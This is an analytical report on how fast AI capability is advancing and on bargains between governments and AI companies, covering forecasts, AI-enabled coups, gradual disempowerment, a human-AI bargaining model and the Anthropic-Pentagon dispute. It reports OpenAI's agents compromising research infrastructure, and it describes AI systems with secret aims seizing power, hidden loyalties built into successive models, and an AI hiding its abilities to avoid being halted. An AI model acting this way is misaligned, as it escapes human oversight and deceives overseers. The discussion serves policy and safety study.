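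The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model of about March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary research. In that case the record shows a company catching up once. The loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Two indices that combine many capability tests show no such break in trend. METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

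Scores on tests of what models can do have also risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3 gives a system small interactive puzzles without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

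AI performance on practical work is more uneven. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved watching a training run, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

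Over longer periods, *METR Time Horizons* tracks the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For models released in 2024 and 2025, that length doubled roughly every three and a half months, which is about a tenfold increase a year. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress sped up when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. But one of its four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

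Computing power has grown more steadily. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, more than to growth in computing power.

Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics,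 by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent in September.

Forecasters did better on 2025 alone. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The main miss was on a cybersecurity test, where models beat the forecast by 20 points. Forecasters seem to have predicted steady progress reasonably well but missed the speed-up, which is what matters to an incumbent deciding how long it can wait.

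### When AI does the research

AI systems that improve AI could make progress faster still. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

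A pseudonymous blogger offers a less dramatic explanation in a thread of short posts, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, when it began large-scale reasoning training, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have got the same gain later. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 were not good enough.

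Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to work out what would happen if AI did all of this research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a more capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces a more capable AI. The question is whether the loop speeds up by itself when computing power stays fixed.

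A simplified version shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the quality of AI software doubles $r$ times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose also that doubling the software's quality multiplies each year's effort by $2^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is 1 if extra labour is fully useful and lower if researchers have to queue for computers to run experiments. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by

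$$2^{(\alpha r - 1)/r}.$$

Progress accelerates if $\alpha r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below. Davidson and Daniel Eth put $r$ at around 1.2 in 2025, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling makes growth about 12 percent faster if there is no shortage of computing, but about 21 percent slower if $\alpha$ is 0.5. A modest disagreement about computing bottlenecks is therefore enough to change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

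*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. The estimates assume that AI can already fully automate AI research, and they come from a model with several guessed inputs. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also at Forethought, illustrate the political problem by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts a little over a day.

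The METR assessment only partly persuaded Davidson. Research at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computing, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless. But the speed-up does not rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace, and Davidson thinks it "could still go either way". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less cautious and says a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this loop.) OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki has asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

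### The case for slow effects

Rapid progress in AI does not imply that society will change at the same speed. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) makes the best-known argument against that assumption. It counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. After a model improves, somebody has to build a product on it, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to change their rules and jobs around it. In many fields the last steps lag the first by decades, largely because mistakes are dangerous and people want evidence before they trust a machine. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) similarly observes that when computers learned to hold a conversation,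 "not much about the world changed".

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate, for a period of much stronger models, the case that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes more than progress in capability will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a clinical trial takes years because regulators need to know whether the drug is safe. They also want to know which parts of testing a reformed regulator could do faster, for instance by computer simulation.

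They also doubt how much the rapid gains show. Most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The striking mathematical results fit this view, since a finished proof is easy to check.

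This argument is strong for hospitals, schools and most of the economy, but weaker for bargaining, because a newcomer can gain power over an incumbent without waiting for the whole society to reorganise. The AI companies are young, build the tools themselves, and have strong reasons to reorganise their work around them. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (2026), from September, reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 working days of labour for every day of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the November figure was $2,400. If government departments adopt AI as slowly as Kapoor and his co-authors expect while its makers adopt it this fast, slow diffusion widens the gap between them.

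OpenAI also reports that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that people still set its priorities. So people limit how fast even the fastest adopters can move.

### Cheap copies and quicker officials

Leads in AI capability currently do not last long. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in December 2026 that the best model with weights anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months. Anyone with enough computers can run an open model without asking its maker, so a government or a bank does not have to accept one company's terms to use a capability that is half a year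 old.

Criminals and rival states can also get the copies, and a follower's constant delay matters more when progress is fast. In OpenAI's loss record, six months of progress amounts to about 0.078 at the new rate, compared with about 0.011 at the old one, so a follower with the same delay is now much further behind.

Incumbents can also use AI to shorten their own procedures. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, after a reviewer in the pilot said it took minutes to do work that had taken three days. A month later CNN reported that staff had complained that Elsa cited studies that did not exist. A tool like this can speed up the paperwork around a clinical trial, but patients still take as long to recover or relapse. Some official delay is also deliberate. Consultations, appeals and second votes give people time to object, and an institution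 that automates them away may decide faster but weaken its claim to have the final say.

Quick decisions don't always have the intended effect, even inside one company. In July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it further restricted its Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing that researchers used for Astra-class models in the affected training fell by 59 percent, but they shifted to other models, which made up about 85 percent of the drop. Most of the computing still went into training, even though OpenAI had the authority, data and staff to act within days, and no government has all of these over an AI company.

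### Which clock matters for a bargain

The pace of AI can be measured in at least three ways. Capability, as tests measure it, now changes in months. Deployment across an economy probably takes years or decades. Powell's condition depends directly on neither, because it compares what each side could secure for itself if bargaining ended and it used its power. The third measure, and the one an incumbent should watch, is how fast those outcomes change, which varies by field.

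When a few people can use an AI system without anyone else's cooperation, their power in a confrontation closely tracks the system's capability. Hacking is the clearest case, since a model that can break into a network doesn't need the network's owners to reorganise first. Other work needs factories, soldiers or public consent. An AI company with no army, for example, cannot collect taxes however good its model is. In these cases usable power tracks deployment, and Kapoor and colleagues' argument applies almost in full.

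Deployment also changes the balance of power by making the incumbent dependent on its supplier. A ministry that has run its payments on one company's model for five years would suffer badly from a break with the company, even if the model had not improved in that time. This dependence develops more slowly than a jump in hacking ability, and officials can more easily overlook it because each contract looks like ordinary purchasing.

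Forethought estimates that three years of progress could happen in one. If usable power did keep pace with capability, that would shorten a four-year rise to two years or less, and with the numbers used earlier, the bargain would fail.

The incumbent also has to act on a forecast, because the condition depends on what the newcomer will be able to take next year. A government that trusted the superforecasters whose predictions Todd scored would have thought it had more time than it did. But a government that treats every jump in a test score as a jump in usable power may try to seize a company that is years from threatening it, and so break a bargain that would have held.

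## Does AI remove the dependence on which co-optation rests?

The bargains that lasted did so mainly because each side needed the other. Newcomers such as the East India Company needed charters and loans, while rulers needed skilled people, obedient soldiers, and a tax base. Advanced AI could weaken both sides' needs, though probably at different speeds.

### What each side would still need

An AI company needs fewer employees as its systems improve, but its need for capital has grown because the computers its agents run on cost money. Its dependence on physical inputs is even harder to escape. An AI system can help design a chip, but making one takes a factory, and a data centre stands on land that a government's police can enter. A company could do without other people's chips and electricity only if robots could build and run the whole supply chain, starting with the mines, and those mines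 would still be in some government's territory.

AI can draft a contract or predict how a judge will rule, but a ruling matters because bailiffs and police will enforce it. An AI company relies on the state's force to make customers pay and to protect its buildings from thieves and foreign armies. It also relies on the state for much of its legitimacy. Its AI might persuade the public to support it, but people accept that it owns its models largely because it is the legal owner.

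AI seems to make the people a ruler depends on easier to replace. Much official work consists of reading, writing and checking documents, which language models already do. Soldiers are harder to replace, because that takes drones and robots as well as software, and people would still have to maintain the machines for some time. A ruler would need fewer taxpayers if AI systems produced most of the country's output, since the state could then fund itself with taxes from a few companies.

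If this is right, a government could stop needing most of its citizens well before AI companies stop needing governments. The bargain between the state and the owners of AI might then hold, since each would still depend on the other, but neither would have much reason to bargain with anyone else.

Nobody knows how soon that could happen. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but every human occupation only by 2116. Those two milestones should fall close together, so the answers seem to depend heavily on the wording of the question. Forecasters have also mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress.

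### Coups without supporters

A dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd and clerks who will run the ministries, and any of them may refuse, resign or change sides. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end this dependence. Power is spread through society today because governing takes many people, but AI systems that outperform the best human experts, together with robots, could do their work. Military competition would push states to use these systems, and leaders would press for ones that obeyed them personally. A leader who got them could seize power without persuading anyone, and later replace even the allies who had helped. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that AI could end a dictator's dependence on the coalition of supporters who can now abandon him.

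The argument assumes far more capable AI than existed in 2025. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. It also quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, a cost that could fall below $1 with mass production.

That military systems would obey one person is a separate assumption, since many officials and lawyers would insist that the systems follow the law. In Forethought's more plausible scenario, an army rushes during a crisis to train its robots to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

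Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that armies are very slow to buy new technology. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took four or five years under the pressure of war, and that an army that moves slowly for years and then rushes will have had little practice at checking what it buys. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a partly automated army might be enough for a coup. But in those coups the rest of the army stood aside because its soldiers believed the plotters had already won. A coup of that kind still depends on what human soldiers think, even if AI makes them easier to deceive.

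*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A regime can imprison a disloyal official but not a model, and a system without fear or conscience has no human reason to stay loyal. Automation would also leave the regime with more unemployed and resentful citizens. These risks should worry a dictator, although a regime can retrain or delete a model, which it cannot do to a general. But disloyal AI might not make everyone else safer. Forethought accepts that someone might seize power with AI systems that secretly had other aims, and thinks those systems might then take power themselves, much as the mamluks did from al-Salih's son.

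A company's chief executive could use the same method to capture a state. The executive could have each generation of AI systems build a hidden loyalty to the executive into the next, until the state's armed forces bought systems with that loyalty.

### States that do not need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that most people could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The paper argues that a larger reason is that neither can run without people. In the United States, for example, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms and states that keep human workers will lose ground to those that don't, and institutions will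 have less and less reason to give people what they want.

A state depends on people in three main ways. It taxes their income. It recruits its police and soldiers from among them, so it risks a mutiny if it mistreats the population too badly. And it relies on officials and judges who use discretion when they apply the law. AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or some other resource and can ignore its citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago applies the same comparison to companies as well as governments, and expects both to stop paying for education and welfare once people no longer bring in revenue.

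Norway, a rich democracy with a great deal of oil, is the usual counterexample. One explanation is that its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, which would be good news for other established democracies. Hadshar suggests another, that Norway depends much less on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. These cases are too few to show which explanation is right, and if AI came to supply nearly all of a state's revenue, Norway's experience would be a poor guide to what happened next.

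Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, and Hadshar expects them to do some of this. But citizens who live on such payments would receive spoils but no power, like the holders of public jobs in the Gulf monarchies. Kulveit and colleagues add that the payments would give the state a new hold over its citizens. Qureshi pointed out that democracies already let retired and unemployed people vote. That is only moderately reassuring, because they vote alongside workers whom the state still needs. Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to take the vote away, but she imagines elections in which parties compete over the size of the payments while a few owners of AI companies decide foreign policy and what to invest in.

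*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for leaving out politics. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence leads to another, with almost no resistance. But people threatened by new machines have often organised. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. Countries will also respond differently. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's ruling party keeps tighter control over its companies, so Jedlička doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere.

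People may react before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. The "social singularity" of the title is a similar break in politics, caused by people acting on their expectation that AI will transform society. This break could slow AI down or even stop it.

The historical examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it works. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the army helped suppress the Luddites. Jedlička admits that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario might run for years before anything interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that a state with good enough AI surveillance might stop protests before they began. Whether resistance works therefore depends largely on timing. A strike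 by programmers hurts companies only while they need programmers, and a crowd has a better chance while the police are people who might refuse an order.

Competition might also keep power spread out. 80,000 Hours mentions the possibility that no developer pulls far ahead and ordinary customers get nearly the best models, which could make people more equal. The short leads between developers in 2026 are some evidence for this.

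### Professionals with nothing to lose

Peter Turchin, who studies why societies fall into revolution and civil war, expects political unrest from lawyers who lose work to AI. In a blog post from the early days of ChatGPT, he argues that poor and angry people rarely overthrow a government by themselves. They need leaders, who usually come from "counter-elites", educated people shut out of the elite. Many of these leaders have been lawyers, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. Earlier machines mostly replaced manual workers, but AI threatens people with degrees, who know how to organise.

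The United States already had too many lawyers before ChatGPT. It had 1.5 for every thousand people in 1970 and about 4 by 2010. Starting salaries had split into two groups, with about a quarter of new lawyers earning around $190,000, about half earning around $60,000, and almost nobody in between. Many in the lower-paid group also owed $160,000 or more in student loans. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. In his reading of history, such a surplus usually leads to a revolution or a civil war.

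The rise in revolutionaries after China abolished its exam in 1905 fits this theory well. The American evidence is weaker. Automating 44 percent of legal work might eliminate a smaller share of legal jobs, since cheaper lawyers might find more clients. One reader objected that the United States has no large generation of angry young people. Turchin agreed that the number of people at the most dangerous age was falling, but did not think that number was the most important cause of instability. The same reader noted that Jack Goldstone, a historian of revolutions on whom Turchin relies, later decided that he had understated the role of ideology. Unemployed lawyers would need a story about who had wronged them and what should come next, and Jedlička thinks hostility to AI and its owners could provide one.

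Turchin's argument seems to conflict with the idea that rulers will soon need nobody, but he also describes what happens to a group that cannot fight back. As cars and tractors replaced horses, their number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. This decline caused almost no political disturbance because horses have no social power. Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues fear, in effect, that people could end up in the same position.

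Both could be right about different periods. 80,000 Hours thinks junior office jobs may well be the first to disappear, and replacing soldiers and police will probably take longer. In between, a government would face many displaced professionals while still relying on human troops who might sympathise with them. That period would be dangerous for the government and may be the professionals' best chance to win a lasting share of power.

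### When absorption works too well

Ruling groups usually shared power because they needed the people they shared it with. An incumbent that fully absorbs AI may therefore stop co-opting anyone. Judged by who can overrule whom, the incumbent would have succeeded completely, but everyone else would have lost the means to hold it to its promises.

Mahmud II needed a loyal artillery corps to destroy the Janissaries, and he then had to keep the gunners loyal. A ruler with obedient autonomous weapons would have no gunners to satisfy. AI could also reduce a company's dependence on its staff. OpenAI's employees helped to bring Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. If AI systems did nearly all of the research, a similar threat would give employees little leverage, whether they were defending a chief executive or trying to restrain one.

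This reversal requires capable AI systems controlled by one person or a small group. If the courts, the legislature, the opposition and several rival companies each had good systems of their own, they would still have to bargain with one another, though perhaps not with the public. Some rulers would also keep sharing power out of habit or conviction, but Hadshar regards that as a poor guarantee, since people who seize power may be less likely than most to have such convictions. Rules about who controls these systems therefore matter most while the ruler still needs other people's consent.

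### AI systems as a party to the bargain

In all these arguments, AI serves somebody. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what would happen if AI systems were themselves the other party. In biology, mutualism is a relationship in which each species does better with the other than without it. The hope is that people and AI will need each other and so keep treating each other well. Mohseni's model assumes only that AI systems act as if they had goals, which may differ from ours. It doesn't assume that they have feelings or wishes.

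People and the AI divide one unit of resources. The model uses these quantities:

- $x$ is the share that people get, and the AI gets $1-x$;
- $\kappa$ (kappa) is the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources;
- $\theta$ (theta) is its independence, or the fraction of its productivity that would remain without human help;
- $\bar{x}$ is the share people need to keep supplying their labour, institutions and infrastructure;
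- $x_h$ is the share that would make people as well off as they were before AI;
- $\alpha$ (alpha) is the AI's alignment, or the weight it gives to people's welfare relative to its own goal;
- $\delta$ (delta) and $\gamma$ (gamma) are the fractions that people and the AI would lose if bargaining failed;
- $p$ is the AI's bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience and speed.

Suppose the AI does not care about people at all, so $\alpha$ is 0, and neither side's threats cost the AI anything. With human help it produces $\kappa(1-x)$, and alone it produces $\kappa\theta$, so it gains from a deal only if $x$ is below $1-\theta$. People gain only if $x$ is above $x_h$, and they can help only if they get at least $\bar{x}$. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other therefore exists only if

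$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x},\, x_h).$$

Capability does not appear in this condition, because it multiplies what the AI gets with people and what it gets without them by the same factor. Whether an AI has to give people something in return for their help therefore depends on whether it needs them, however capable it is. AI also makes people's own resources more productive, so they need a smaller share to be as well off as before. In Mohseni's version, if AI makes those resources three times as productive, the share people need, $x_h$, is a third, and a deal is possible until the AI's independence reaches two-thirds. If it makes them ten times as productive, the limit is 90 percent.

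Even if a deal is possible, it may be a bad one for people. Suppose they would keep only half of their former welfare if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could then hold them to about half, even if it depended on them completely. The Mughal emperor accepted a similar bargain when he took a pension from the East India Company.

Threats can partly replace dependence. If people could do damage $\gamma$ to the AI, the limit on its independence would rise by about that amount. For threats to work on a fully independent AI, $\gamma$ would have to exceed $x_h$. The same act of sabotage matters less as the AI grows, because $\gamma$ measures damage relative to everything the AI can produce. An AI that pays people only because it fears their threats would also be better off without them.

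After that, people have to rely on the AI caring about them. With $x_h$ at a third, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.84 in the model when $\kappa$ is 10, and 0.98 when $\kappa$ is 100. Alignment has to be this close to perfect only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become more valuable to it as its capability grows. Mohseni tested over 16,000 combinations of the variables. About 42 percent required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when that value stayed fixed.

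#### Promises from a stronger AI

Mohseni adds the commitment problem from Powell's theory. Suppose people make a deal with an AI while it still needs them, and then choose whether to halt its development or let it become stronger and more independent. They will halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them than the present one, even when continuing on other terms would benefit both sides. If the AI could commit in advance to giving them a certain share later, they would halt only when no terms for continuing would benefit both sides.

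In one numerical example, people halt wastefully in 65 percent of the possible later situations when the AI does not care about them. With moderate alignment, at an $\alpha$ of 0.8, the share rises to 86 percent, because the first deal is already so good that people have more to lose. It falls to zero only when $\alpha$ passes about 0.995. The percentages depend on the chosen numbers, but the example suggests that an AI that treats people well today could make them more reluctant to let it grow.

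A binding promise would have to constrain an AI system that may later outwit whoever enforces it, so Mohseni recommends arranging one while people can still halt the system. They must also know when to halt it, because a rule that stops every highly capable system gives even a well-aligned one a reason to hide its ability.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts, which is about as close as anyone has come to offering them a share. Mohseni expects such rights to keep the peace only while trading with people is worth more to an AI than breaking the agreement. Once the AI needs nothing from people, someone else has to enforce the contract. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about people.

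#### Who has something to withhold

Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. If new jobs that only people can do keep appearing, the dependence could last. Mohseni also accepts that an AI which could get everything it wanted without taking people's land or energy might leave them alone. The model also simplifies by treating all AI systems as one party. If AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and $\alpha$ measures how much those people care about everyone else. The model then applies to Forethought's dictator as well as to a machine with aims of its own.

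If several similar groups of people can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Only a group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, has leverage. In Mohseni's example, 5 percent of the population controls such an input and stays better off than before AI, even with no alignment, until the AI is 92 percent independent. The other 95 percent need an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off when the AI is only half independent. This difference comes entirely from assuming that they have less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. With the small group's advantages, they would need no alignment at that point, so their prospects depend heavily on whether they can organise while the AI still needs something from them.

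## What are governments doing with AI companies now?

In the eighteen months to December 2026, the US government used or threatened nearly every instrument that earlier governments had used on printers, telegraph companies and radio stations. It bought AI systems, discussed owning shares in AI companies, gave technology executives military rank, forced models off the market and reportedly asked for secrecy. Congress passed almost no new laws for any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in most of it, and who can overrule whom depends on the instrument.

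### Shares

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner of the AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing this with Sam Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund would pass the profits on to Americans. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had proposed that the government take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that on economics they "aren't that far apart". He was under pressure from his own side too. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the podcast of his former adviser Steve Bannon had repeatedly attacked AI companies.

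In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts the company's valuation at $850 billion, which would make the stake worth about $42 billion. Altman wanted other AI companies to do the same, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have followed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said Anthropic and the White House had never discussed a stake. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described OpenAI's talks as early, and Stan pointed out in June that no legal mechanism for such a stake existed.

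The government had already invested in many private companies by then. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) counts 30 announced investments, worth $26.7 billion, since Trump returned to office. The largest used grant money that Congress had approved under President Biden and made the government the biggest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, with 10 percent. Intel was struggling and needed the cash, but OpenAI was offering its shares for nothing, so people have looked for other motives, such as government contracts or goodwill before it sells shares to the public.

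OpenAI's offer reverses co-optation, because the newcomer would be giving the incumbent a share. The closest precedent is probably the payments that the East India Company promised the Mughal emperor in return for Bengal's taxes. A 5 percent stake would bring the government money but very little control, unless it came with special rights. It might even weaken the government's position, because a president who sends voters a yearly cheque from OpenAI's profits has a reason not to let regulators reduce those profits. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises this conflict. Sanders's 50 percent stake, with ordinary voting rights, would let the government block most of what the other owners wanted. If the government took the shares without paying, it would be close to seizure.

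### Rank

On 13 June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The four kept their jobs and joined a unit called Detachment 201 to give the Army part-time advice on adopting new technology.

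This looks like formal co-optation in Selznick's sense, since the rank is highly visible but carries little authority; any colonel can overrule a lieutenant colonel. But the Army wanted these men because few of its own people had their expertise, and officials tend to follow advice they cannot check. The four were also advising a customer. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI. The contract must have been in preparation for longer than that, so Weil's commission can hardly have caused it, but this kind of overlap gave Tennessee's agricultural colleges their influence inside the TVA.

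### Procurement: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is much better documented because it went to court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only as a contract, because it couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

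In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration had just renamed the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on weapons that act without people. It argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree.

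Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created with foreign saboteurs in mind, and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, because the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

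Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, a ban that would have reached far beyond the military. The Pentagon made the designation formal in the first days of March. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, and the government did not rebut this. On 4 March, after the Pentagon had signed the designation, its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

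The Pentagon argued, in a memorandum by Michael, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Michael later said that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Thayer (2026) argues more generally, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure of what they have. The worry is reasonable, because voters choose the government but had no say in choosing Amodei. But a buyer with this worry can buy from someone else, and the penalties went far beyond that.

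Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| Law the Pentagon used | Court | Ruling | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of the military code | Federal district court, San Francisco | 27 August 2026: unlawful, as were Trump's and Hegseth's orders | Court has barred enforcement; Axios expected an appeal |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Court of Appeals, Washington | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October; case still open in November |

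Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

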